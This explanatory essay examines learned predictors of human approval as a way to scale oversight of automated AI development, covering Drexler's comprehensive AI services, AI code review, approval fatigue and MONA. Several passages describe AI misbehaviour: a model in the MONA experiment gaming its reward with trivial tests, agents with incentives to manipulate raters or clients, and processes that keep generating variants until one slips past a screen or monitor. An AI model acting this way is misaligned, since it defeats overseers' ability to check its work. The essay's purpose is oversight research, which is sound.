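# Learned predictive models of human approval as a way to scale oversight

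## Automated AI development and models that predict approval

AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them, and they do a growing share of the research behind their successors. In an automated development process, AI systems design, train, test or improve software or other AI systems, with little human involvement in the individual steps. Such a process can produce code, designs and trained models faster than people can judge them. One proposed remedy is to train another model on human judgments to predict what people would approve or disapprove of, and to use its predictions in place of most human checking.

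Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. For oversight, however, quantity is the relevant measure, because a person or a system has to decide about every line. The company found that human code review had become a new bottleneck, an instance of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude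 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

Human review is also limited in public code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that a project can merge or reject) that AI agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and more than half of the rest had comments from AI reviewers only. In projects where both agents and humans submitted changes, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' requests and a similar share of humans'. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' requests were instructions to a coding agent, compared with less than 2% of their comments on humans' requests.

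Some AI development work can be checked without human opinion. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Timing the program and running the tests is enough to determine whether an attempt is an improvement. Few design decisions can be measured this way. A person has to judge whether a change does what the client really wanted, or whether a side effect matters.

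### Comprehensive AI services

Guiding AI development with predictions of human approval is part of a wider picture that Drexler (2019) called comprehensive AI services. *Reframing Superintelligence*, his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a large collection of systems, each performing tasks for a client, who may be a person or another program. Earlier writers had typically pictured a single agent with its own goals that makes plans about the world and might rewrite itself to pursue those goals better. Translation is a favourite example of a service. A translation system takes in text and puts out text, which completes the task. It might draw on more chemistry, history and psychology than any human translator knows and still not need a plan about the future of the world.

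Drexler treats developing new AI services as itself a service, which includes interpreting what a client wants, proposing a design, training and testing it, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. AI can take over these steps one at a time, until AI systems together can provide more or less any service people ask for. Drexler equates this ability with general intelligence, and no single system has to possess it. AI tools would speed up research into better AI tools, so each improvement could help produce the next without any one system modifying itself. The systems that do the development also stay separate from the systems they build, so people can test a product before anyone relies on it. Drexler lists predictive models of human approval, disapproval and controversy among the components that a development process could use.

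### Three ways to build an approval predictor

An approval predictor is any learned model that estimates how likely a person is to approve of an action, a design or some other output. The estimate may be a probability or a score that rises with it. Developers can build one in at least three ways, which differ mainly in what people have to do.

The first is a reward model, also called a preference model. People look at two outputs for the same task and pick the better one, and the model learns to give each output a numerical score, r, that fits their choices. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

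P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 comes to about 73%. So the model expects roughly 73 people in 100 to prefer A. Training consists of adjusting the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the choices people made. For a single comparison the loss is

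loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the person did choose A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. Each training step raises the score of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, and the push is stronger the more the choice surprised the model.

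The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so if both were 10 points higher, A would still win 73% of the time. Comparisons therefore teach the model which of two designs people like better, but not whether people would accept either, since even two terrible designs can score 2 and 1.

A classifier trained on yes/no labels deals with that problem directly, because people approve or reject each output on its own. The model gives the output a score s and converts it to a probability of approval, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). This is the same curve as before, with zero in place of a competing output's score. The loss is −ln(p) if the person approved the output and −ln(1 − p) if they rejected it.

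Ordinary software work produces labels of this sort. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts from 11,048 closed pull requests by coding agents, of which projects merged 6,774 and rejected 4,274. A classifier that always predicted a merge would be right about 61% of the time, so 70% accuracy would be only about nine points better than that baseline. The labels also need cleaning, because a merge is good evidence of approval only if a person looked at the pull request. The study dropped 1,249 cases in which no person had left a comment, because they offered no context for a human decision.

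The third way needs no new training, at least in its simplest form. A developer writes down what reviewers look for and gives a general language model these criteria together with the output to be judged. Such a list of criteria is known as a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for turning one into a single number:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

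Here x is the task, y the output, c₁ to c_K the criteria, s the score that the model gives on each criterion, and w the weight of that criterion. For example, a proposed code change might be judged on three criteria: it does what the client asked (weight 0.5), it leaves unrelated files alone (0.3), and it comes with tests (0.2). A change that meets the first two but lacks tests scores 0.8. One that does what the client asked and has tests, but also rewrites unrelated files, scores 0.7. Many human reviewers would reject the second change outright, but a weighted sum can't express a veto unless someone builds one in. A score of 0.8 also doesn't mean that 80% of people would approve.

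With a rubric, human judgment enters mostly through the criteria, so the score predicts approval only as far as the criteria capture what people care about. People may play no part in the scoring. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models score sample answers, and a smaller judge learns to reproduce the median of their scores on each criterion. The criteria are also hard to write. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, says the early practice of having experts write rubrics does not scale, and finds that rubrics extracted by machine are often redundant or even contradictory. Rubrics are attractive because a person can read the criteria, whereas a Bradley–Terry score alone gives no reasons.

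The three overlap in practice. Some reward models now write an assessment before giving a verdict, and developers can train a language-model judge on human comparisons or yes/no labels.

### Reward, ranker and screen

The same predictor can sit at three different points in a development process.

A predictor of human approval can be used as a reward during training. The system being trained produces an output, the predictor scores it, and the training algorithm changes the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward models began as a way to train agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, fitted a model to the comparisons, and trained the agent on the model's scores. Drexler cited that work as evidence that a learned model of a human observer's approval can help a system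 learn difficult tasks.

Training agents is still a major use of reward models in 2026, though the agents are now mostly language models. *RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into those that output a number and those that judge in text. Its method turns textual judgments into a reward by ranking answers against a set of "anchor" answers. The trained model improved as the researchers added anchors and gave the judge more computing time.

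A ranker does not change the system that produces the outputs. It scores several candidates, and the process keeps the one with the highest score. The core of Drexler's sketch of an AI design service works this way. The service generates candidate designs, simulates them, and scores them against the client's objectives and constraints, including unstated constraints.

The final step is a screen, which passes an output, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. In Drexler's design service, finished designs also go through AI-supported screening before anyone deploys them. A screen can err by passing an output it should have blocked (a miss) or by blocking an acceptable one (a false alarm).

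Ranking depends only on how scores compare with each other, while screening depends on their level. Suppose a reward model scores three designs 2, 1 and −1. A ranker picks the first. If the scores were −3, −4 and −6, it would make the same pick, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give the same probability for every pair, because the differences between scores are the same. A screen may need to pass most of the first batch and block all of the second, but comparisons alone give it no basis for doing so. It needs a cut-off, which someone has to set using cases where people gave a yes or no. A single cut-off may not be enough if people only compared outputs for the same task, because nothing in the training then fixes the level of the scores from one task to the next.

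Using the predictor as a reward also puts it under more optimization pressure than using it as a screen. A screen judges an output that already exists, whereas a reward shapes thousands of rounds of training, which gives a system far more chances to find outputs that score well without being good.

AI reviewers make some of the decisions about approving code changes at Anthropic. When the company launched its Code Review product in March 2026, AI agents commented on pull requests and a person still decided whether to approve them, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Clinton describes a more automated process in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and some codebases require human approval for every change. In others, AI reviewers can approve changes themselves, and people then check a sample of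 those approvals weighted towards the riskier ones. A new AI reviewer only posts comments until staff trust it. In November 2026 the company began offering customers a similar service, *Claude Ship*, which reviews changes and applies the customer's own approval policy. Kobie noted in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (2026) that the service comes with a warning that it may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

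These reviewers are approval predictors in a slightly loose sense, because they look for defects, which is closely related to predicting whether a person would approve the code but not the same. The Claude Code team aims to minimize human review time without increasing the number of reverted changes or incidents, rather than tuning its process to match human verdicts (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026).

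People disagree about how well one AI reviewer catches what another misses. Clinton argues that agents with separate, narrow assignments do not share biases and blind spots. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is Claude, which also writes about 90% of the code under review. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. One developer's logs cannot establish a general miss rate, and a second pass by Claude might have caught some of those bugs too. Still, such a high rate gives some reason to doubt that separate assignments are enough to make copies of one model independent.

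## Drexler's proposal and its premises

Drexler proposed models that predict how people would react to almost any action or event, trained on the record of how people have reacted before. This is broader than the work of the AI reviewers now in use, which mostly look for defects in code. He wrote his report as a series of shared documents between late 2016 and late 2018. In it, he presents the models as something that advanced machine learning could produce, but he gives no experimental evidence. He discusses them in a short section of their own and describes further uses in the sections on development, design and medical research.

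Drexler expected safety to depend on more than predictive models of human concerns and approval. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, lists these models last among seven features of AI development that people could use to make it safer. The list also includes competition between systems, and arrangements in which some systems propose plans and others criticize them.

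### What the models would learn from, and what they would do

The idea owes a good deal to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Drexler quotes his observation that machines can learn what people approve of by reading as well as by watching, because nearly everything people have written concerns someone doing something and someone else having an opinion about it. Drexler also cites a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), in which Russell said that machines could be taught human values using books, films and the web, which show "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". Russell wanted to give machines roughly the values people would like them to have, whereas the models Drexler describes only have to predict people's reactions.

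Drexler lists many training sources, including news, history, fiction, science fiction, advice columns, sitcoms, tweets, CCTV footage, legal codes, court records and works of moral philosophy. Court records pair acts with verdicts, and advice columns pair situations with someone's judgment of them. Fiction adds reactions to things that have never happened. To find the gaps, he suggests a crowd-sourced game in which people try to "fool the AI" with difficult cases. Each wrong prediction they provoke becomes a new training example.

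Such a model can supply defaults. A client who asks for a design leaves most requirements unstated, and the model can fill in the features people usually want and the concerns they usually have. Drexler calls these predictions priors, meaning expectations a system starts with before it learns about the particular case.

Predicted disapproval can suggest or impose constraints on a system's actions and side effects, some absolute and some that only count against an option. A design service can use it to remove options with "predictable but excessively negative unintended effects" before the client sees them. For medical research, Drexler proposes using predicted concern to direct scarce human attention to the parts of a plan that need it.

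He also connects the models to researcher Stuart Armstrong's idea of low-impact AI, meaning AI designed to keep its unintended effects small. Any action has countless effects, nearly all trivial, and a model of what people approve of contains information about which effects they consider important.

Some mistakes in these uses are worse than others. If the predictor suggests a wrong default, the client can see it and object, but if it removes a good option, nobody may ever know the option existed.

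### Participation, guidance and monitoring

A development process that waits for people is slow, and competition might tempt developers to cut people out. Drexler answers this worry by distinguishing three ways people can be involved. Participation means acting inside the research loop, for example by approving each experiment before the next one starts. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, which steers effort towards whatever works. Monitoring means watching information flows, resource use and the capabilities of finished components, so that someone can intervene. Guidance and monitoring take place outside the loop, so only participation, which is optional, can slow it down.

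The argument applies only to basic research, by which Drexler means work on algorithms, training methods and tools that feed into further research. Such work need not affect the outside world until someone uses it to build an application. Drexler expects many applications to need extensive human involvement, but he does not see this as an obstacle, because finding out what people want is part of designing anything for them. Section 24, on oversight and speed, does not cover application development. It also leaves open which misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should respond, because Drexler expects experience and safety research to inform those policies when they are needed.

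Approval predictors have no role in that section's argument either. Readers have to piece together the idea of using them to screen the outputs of an automated development process from several parts of the report. The training sources and constraints come from sections 22 and 23, the monitoring of finished components from section 24, and the screening of designs and rejection of bad options from section 26. A sentence in the overview links these by describing support for human guidance as a service that can draw on predictions of approval. This reconstruction seems faithful to what Drexler wrote, but it leaves practical questions open, such as where in the loop the screening happens and how cautious it should be.

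Escalation also somewhat weakens the claim about speed. An automatic screen adds very little delay to the loop, but every case it escalates brings a person back in. Suppose a process produces 10,000 changes a week. If the screen escalates 3% of them, people have 300 decisions to make. If it escalates 20%, they have 2,000, and the process must either wait or go ahead without an answer.

### Six premises

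Drexler does not set the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Records of human judgment contain the information needed to tell what people would approve of.
2. Machine learning can extract that information.
3. A model that predicts approval is not itself an agent.
4. Predicted disapproval can remove bad options.
5. Doubtful cases can go to people.
6. Keeping development separate from application shields the predictor from feedback loops.

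If all of this holds, a little human judgment can screen a great deal of machine output.

Suppose an automated process is improving a company's customer-service model, and one of its AI systems proposes a change to the training pipeline, the programs that prepare the data and train the model. The change would add customers' old support chats to the training data and skip the step that strips out names and addresses, because it is slow and garbles useful text. In trial runs, training finishes sooner and the new model solves more test cases.

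Newspapers, court rulings and privacy laws contain plenty of material on companies that misused their customers' details. They contain much less on whether to drop a test that fails one time in fifty, and an automated process makes far more decisions of that kind. The written record also covers people unevenly. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, conceded that books are "very biased" evidence, since they mostly concern kings, princes and elite white men. The game of fooling the AI could fill some of these gaps, but only the ones that somebody thinks of.

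Drexler uses translation as evidence that machines can learn all this. Nobody has formally specified what it means to translate a sentence, but systems trained on huge amounts of text learned to do it. By 2023 he thought language models had already made his models of approval a reality. In the pipeline case, the predictor has to connect a few lines of code that switch off a filter with people's anger about leaked addresses. It might do well on past cases by picking up cues that usually accompany disapproval, such as the word "leak", and then fail on a change with a bland technical description.

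The predictor only receives a description of the pipeline change, returns an estimate and stops. It has no plan for the company and gains nothing if the change goes ahead. Drexler grants that a similar understanding of people could be very dangerous in other uses, such as in autonomous corporations that maximize profit without restraint.

In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) broadly agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single superhuman AI existed. But he thought that Drexler probably underestimated how far the services would converge into something like a single goal-directed agent. A predictor inside such a system could be harmless on its own and still give the rest of the system detailed knowledge of what people notice and dislike. This is one reason some researchers would rather keep human models out of AI systems.

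The predictor estimates a 4% chance that people would approve of training on unfiltered chats, so the screen blocks the change. The process then proposes a variant that keeps the chats but replaces every name and address with an invented one. Drexler hopes for this behaviour, since a better option has taken the place of a bad one. But a process that keeps generating variants until one passes will tend to find those whose faults the predictor cannot detect.

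Suppose the predictor can't reliably predict whether people would approve of the invented names but does predict that they would be concerned. The screen escalates the variant, and the company's privacy officer approves it. Drexler argues that even an imperfect model of approval should contain a more reliable model of concern, so it can often predict that people would want a say even when it can't predict what they would decide. But the worst misses may be confident predictions that are wrong, and those never reach a person. For example, a third change stops removing duplicate chats from the data. It looks routine, the predictor gives it 94%, and it passes without human review. Keeping the duplicates could lead the model to memorize those chats, because language models are more likely to memorize text that they see many times.

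Drexler claims only that separating development from application can insulate the predictor from "perverse feedback loops involving self-modification". In the 2015 interview, Russell had described a crude loop of this general kind, in which a game-playing system gets access to the console and changes the score on the screen instead of playing better. The customer-service model cannot change its score in this way if it has no access to the predictor.

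But an approval predictor is itself an AI service, and the same automated process may build its next version from records that include the current version's decisions. Those records then list the duplicates change as one the company accepted, so the next predictor learns to predict approval for similar changes. The error carries over to the new version even though no system has modified itself.

The second half of the argument looks more vulnerable than the first. Whether the records are rich enough and whether machines can learn from them are questions of degree that researchers can test on a predictor by itself. Removing options, escalating cases and avoiding feedback depend on the process around the predictor, and could fail even if the predictor is very accurate.

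### Predicting approval and predicting consequences

Drexler distinguishes predicting whether people would approve of an event from predicting the event itself. An approval predictor can therefore assess a plan's intended and foreseen consequences, but it may miss those that nobody foresaw.

It helps to split the judgment into its parts. If a change could have consequences e₁, e₂ and so on, of which exactly one will happen, then

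P(approve) = P(e₁ | change) · P(approve | e₁) + P(e₂ | change) · P(approve | e₂) + …

An approval predictor in Drexler's sense estimates the probability that people approve if a given outcome occurs. Something else has to estimate the probability of that outcome, and the two probabilities are then multiplied.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that people would approve the change that stops removing duplicates if no customer's details leak, and a 2% chance if some do. If the forecast puts the risk of a leak at 1%, the overall chance of approval is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 94%, which is why the change passed the screen. If the true risk is 30%, the overall chance is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.02, or about 67%. The whole error comes from the forecast, because the estimates of approval for each outcome are the same in both calculations. Averaging probably understates the effect of this error,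 because many reviewers would refuse a 30% risk of a leak outright.

The predictor should be good at catching plans whose stated purpose is already objectionable. For example, if the process has the goal of raising customer satisfaction scores, it might propose sending the survey only to customers who got a refund. This plan satisfies the goal as written but defeats its purpose, a failure that the AI safety literature calls perverse instantiation. The predictor doesn't need to forecast the plan's effects, because the objectionable part is in the plan itself and most people would object to it. Drexler expects concrete models of what people find acceptable to reduce perverse instantiation substantially.

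Drexler relies on other AI systems to handle unforeseen effects. Some would act as critics, examining the scope and effects of proposed plans, and others would monitor plans and actions, warn of problems and perhaps intervene. He thinks this could work even when the systems making and criticizing the plans are superintelligent. The approval predictor does little to support this ambitious claim, because forecasting what a technical change will do to a model takes knowledge of training methods, and court records and advice columns contain very little of that.

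### Broad tasks, disagreement and misguided approval

The criteria for approval may be relatively straightforward for a self-driving car, but Drexler writes that they may be "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where the old problem of giving AI systems the right values returns. The pipeline change is more like the self-driving car. Drexler's concession about broad tasks is in tension with another passage in the same report, which suggests using approval models to guide and constrain AI services that give strategic advice to powerful people, a task with some of the broadest effects.

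Drexler also says that models meant for broad use must take account of the diversity of human preferences, and of how people approve or disapprove of each other's preferences. A single probability doesn't show this diversity. An estimate of 60% might mean that everyone is mildly in favour but could change their minds, or that six people in ten are firmly in favour and four are firmly against. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but added that this could be difficult. For a screen, doing nothing means blocking the action, which gives any sizeable minority a veto. That may be right for customers' addresses, but it would stop much ordinary work.

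Even an accurate predictor of human approval could pass harmful systems. Drexler warns that systems can do great harm while giving people "what people think they want", and compares them to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy. The predictor would pass products like these because people do approve of them, so predicting the same reactions more accurately wouldn't help.

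Part of Drexler's answer comes in a separate discussion of advice. A system optimized for results has an incentive to manipulate the client, because advice achieves nothing unless someone follows it. If a plan is worth 10 when the client adopts it and nothing otherwise, the system's score is 10 times the probability of adoption. Persuasion that raises this probability from 20% to 90% therefore raises the score from 2 to 9. Drexler proposes optimizing instead for the expected result given that the client accepts the plan. The score is then 10 in both cases, so persuasion adds nothing. He admits that competition may favour persuasive systems anyway.

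The same reasoning suggests caution about selecting whichever design has the highest predicted approval, because doing so gives appealing designs an advantage over good ones. Using predicted approval as a constraint, as Drexler mostly describes it, partly avoids this problem.

### Approval-directed agents

Drexler also refers to approval-directed agents, an idea Paul Christiano put forward in 2014, three years before his experiments with rewards learned from human comparisons. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than the one it expects to lead to the best outcome.

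An approval-directed agent chooses the action with the highest predicted approval, whereas a process behind a screen pursues some other objective and uses predicted approval only as a limit. Suppose three pipeline changes would cut training time by 10%, 25% and 40%, and an overseer would rate them 8, 6 and 1 out of 10 because the faster ones are harder to undo. An approval-directed agent would make the first change, while a process that maximizes speed behind a screen with a pass mark of 5 would make the second.

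The two arrangements also depend on the predictor in different ways. The agent relies on it to identify the action people would rate highest, so one badly overrated action is enough to mislead the agent. The screen relies on the predictor to identify which options fall below the pass mark, and the process then picks the fastest option that passes, however narrowly. Drexler draws only a modest connection between the ideas, suggesting that a general model of human approval could help an approval-directed agent extend what it has learned about specific actions to unfamiliar areas.

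Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested a training method in much the same spirit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop AI agents from learning plans in which an early step makes it possible to cheat at a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action that maximizes

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for later ones, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight. An action that earns little now can therefore pay off by setting up a large reward afterwards. MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's judgment, A, of how much the action improves future prospects:

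r₀ + A

A learned model of approval can provide A. It must not depend on what the agent's action actually led to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high reward but scored poorly on better, held-back tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but did much better on the held-back tests. The researchers also found that the cheating could return if the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

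A screen that judges each change separately could easily miss such a plan. One pipeline change makes a test slightly easier and a later change passes it, but neither looks alarming alone. MONA removes the training incentive for such plans, but it also introduces the gap that Drexler identified. Because real consequences must not influence A, a harm that the overseer fails to foresee doesn't lower it.

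Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the method still rewards a single bad action if it wins approval. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot understand, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for AI with strongly superhuman abilities and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought had limited potential for harm.

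## What people approve and what they would approve on reflection

Christiano imagines an overseer who considers each action at length, but the easiest approvals to collect in bulk are clicks on permission prompts, which people often approve with barely a glance. An approval predictor reproduces the kind of judgment recorded in its training labels, so a developer has to decide which kind those labels should record.

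### One command, three verdicts

Suppose a coding agent is adding a charting library to a project and asks permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. The developer glances at the command and clicks "allow". A careful reader would open the script, see that it downloads a second program from an unfamiliar address and runs it with access to the developer's passwords, and refuse. In this case, the second program only installs some fonts and does no harm.

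The click is actual approval, the yes or no that a person gives with the time, information and attention they have. Considered approval is the answer the same person would give with ample time, relevant information and help, and in this case it is no. Whether the output is good is a separate matter. Here the command did no harm, so the click agreed with the outcome, but only by luck.

People can also reject actions that they would approve on reflection. A hurried developer, alarmed by a command that deletes a folder, may refuse it, while a careful reader would see that the folder holds only temporary files.

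Considered approval seems the best target for a screen, because actual approval reflects people's inattention and nobody knows the outcome when the screen runs. But considered approval is also much harder to observe than actual approval.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on approval fatigue with 1,053 paid professional testers.

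A research vendor recruited testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of most prompts, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

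The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. This implies that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode.

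People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to working developers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result while announcing that the product would become the default. The testers had no stake in the code, so some may have noticed the danger and not cared. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either side raises false alarms. Still, working developers could catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did and still miss most of them.

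In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This isn't necessarily careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic compares this figure with the rate for plans that Claude presents for approval, 39% of which users reject. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they are also much easier to judge because they explain what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the common formats.

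The 97% figure also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, so people let through more than 97% of all actions.

A similar drift appears in code review, where people can see the whole change. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on the code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approval, and the study had no direct measure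 of code quality to rule this out.

### Developers who delegate more check less

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) investigated whether developers who give coding agents a lot of freedom make up for it by examining the riskier actions closely. They surveyed developers who use coding agents, recruiting through social media and the research platform Prolific in August and September 2026, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out bots, duplicates and careless answers. Respondents lived in 25 countries, though nearly two-thirds were in the United States, and 79% used Claude Code.

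Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairs of activity and action type, developers who granted more autonomy also approved more often without close review, with weak to moderate correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. They did not use more safeguards to compensate.

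Overall, 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either, since the figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who had not.

These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they cannot establish that delegating makes people careless. A developer who approves a familiar, low-risk action without close review may be acting sensibly. But 21% said they often approved the reading of passwords or other sensitive files without close review, which is harder to excuse.

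### What a predictor learns from clicks

If users approve 97% of prompts, a model that approves everything predicts their clicks with 97% accuracy. A model that predicted clicks more accurately wouldn't necessarily be better at screening prompts.

Suppose a company trains a predictor on users' responses to 100,000 prompts, of which 100 show dangerous commands. Users refuse 3,000 of the prompts. If they spot dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about 14 of the refusals concern a dangerous command, and the other 86 dangerous commands enter the training data labelled "approved". A predictor that perfectly matches users' behaviour then gives a dangerous command about an 86% chance of approval, so any screen that allows whatever people would probably approve will allow the command.

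If the company set a stricter cut-off and blocked everything with predicted approval below 90%, it might mostly catch commands that developers find unhelpful. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky command. People do refuse dangerous commands somewhat more often than others, but the difference nearly disappears late in a session. Testers then refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, compared with the 3% of all prompts that users refuse.

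Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence of what a user wants. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. A third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing.

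Refusals are ambiguous too. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may be objecting to that one step or to anything that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues describe a user who refused several requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. A predictor trained only on the "no" likewise lacks the information to determine what the refusal covers.

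A model can predict people's decisions accurately without predicting what they would approve on reflection. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicted users' choices about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% on its high-confidence predictions. These figures measure agreement with the choices users made, and would be just as high if those choices were bad but equally predictable.

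### Slow review, hindsight and written rules

The most direct remedy is to pay people to judge a sample of cases slowly, with the script open. This is expensive because 1,000 labels at 20 minutes each take more than 300 hours of work, while clicks cost nothing extra.

Giving people more time does not guarantee a more reliable answer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025) used mouse tracking to record how people read two AI responses before choosing between them. People who re-read a response agreed more with other annotators, but longer reading times were associated with less agreement, perhaps because hard cases took longer. Whatever the reason, a developer who pays reviewers to take more time should check how they use it.

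Another option is to ask people after they have seen what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on shopping advice. Ordinarily, people rate an assistant's advice by the results they expect:

foresight value = b₁·U₁ + b₂·U₂ + …

Here U₁, U₂ and so on are how good each possible result would be for the person, and b₁, b₂ and so on are the probabilities that the person gives them after hearing the advice. The assistant can therefore raise its rating by changing the person's beliefs. Hindsight replaces these beliefs with probabilities from a separate model of the world:

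hindsight value = p₁·U₁ + p₂·U₂ + …

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1 and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the assistant falsely claims that a set has 8K and leaves the customer 90% sure of it, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1.

When Liang and colleagues trained a language model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value to customers fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both. Another language model played the customers and raters during training, so this is weaker evidence about people, but participants in an online study also ended up better off and more satisfied with the hindsight-trained assistant.

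Someone who learns in hindsight that the setup script only installed fonts may well approve it. If one such script in 20 steals passwords, 19 labels in 20 will be "approve", and the predictor will learn to predict approval for running scripts unread. Simulating many possible outcomes and averaging them avoids this problem, but only if the simulation includes the thefts at roughly the right rate. Hindsight labels then depend on forecasting consequences, for which Drexler relied on systems other than the approval predictor.

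Judgments based on written criteria don't depend on luck. A rule such as "never run a downloaded script that nobody has read" applies whether or not the script turns out to be harmful. People can also write such rules when they are rested, but they often decline to commit to them.

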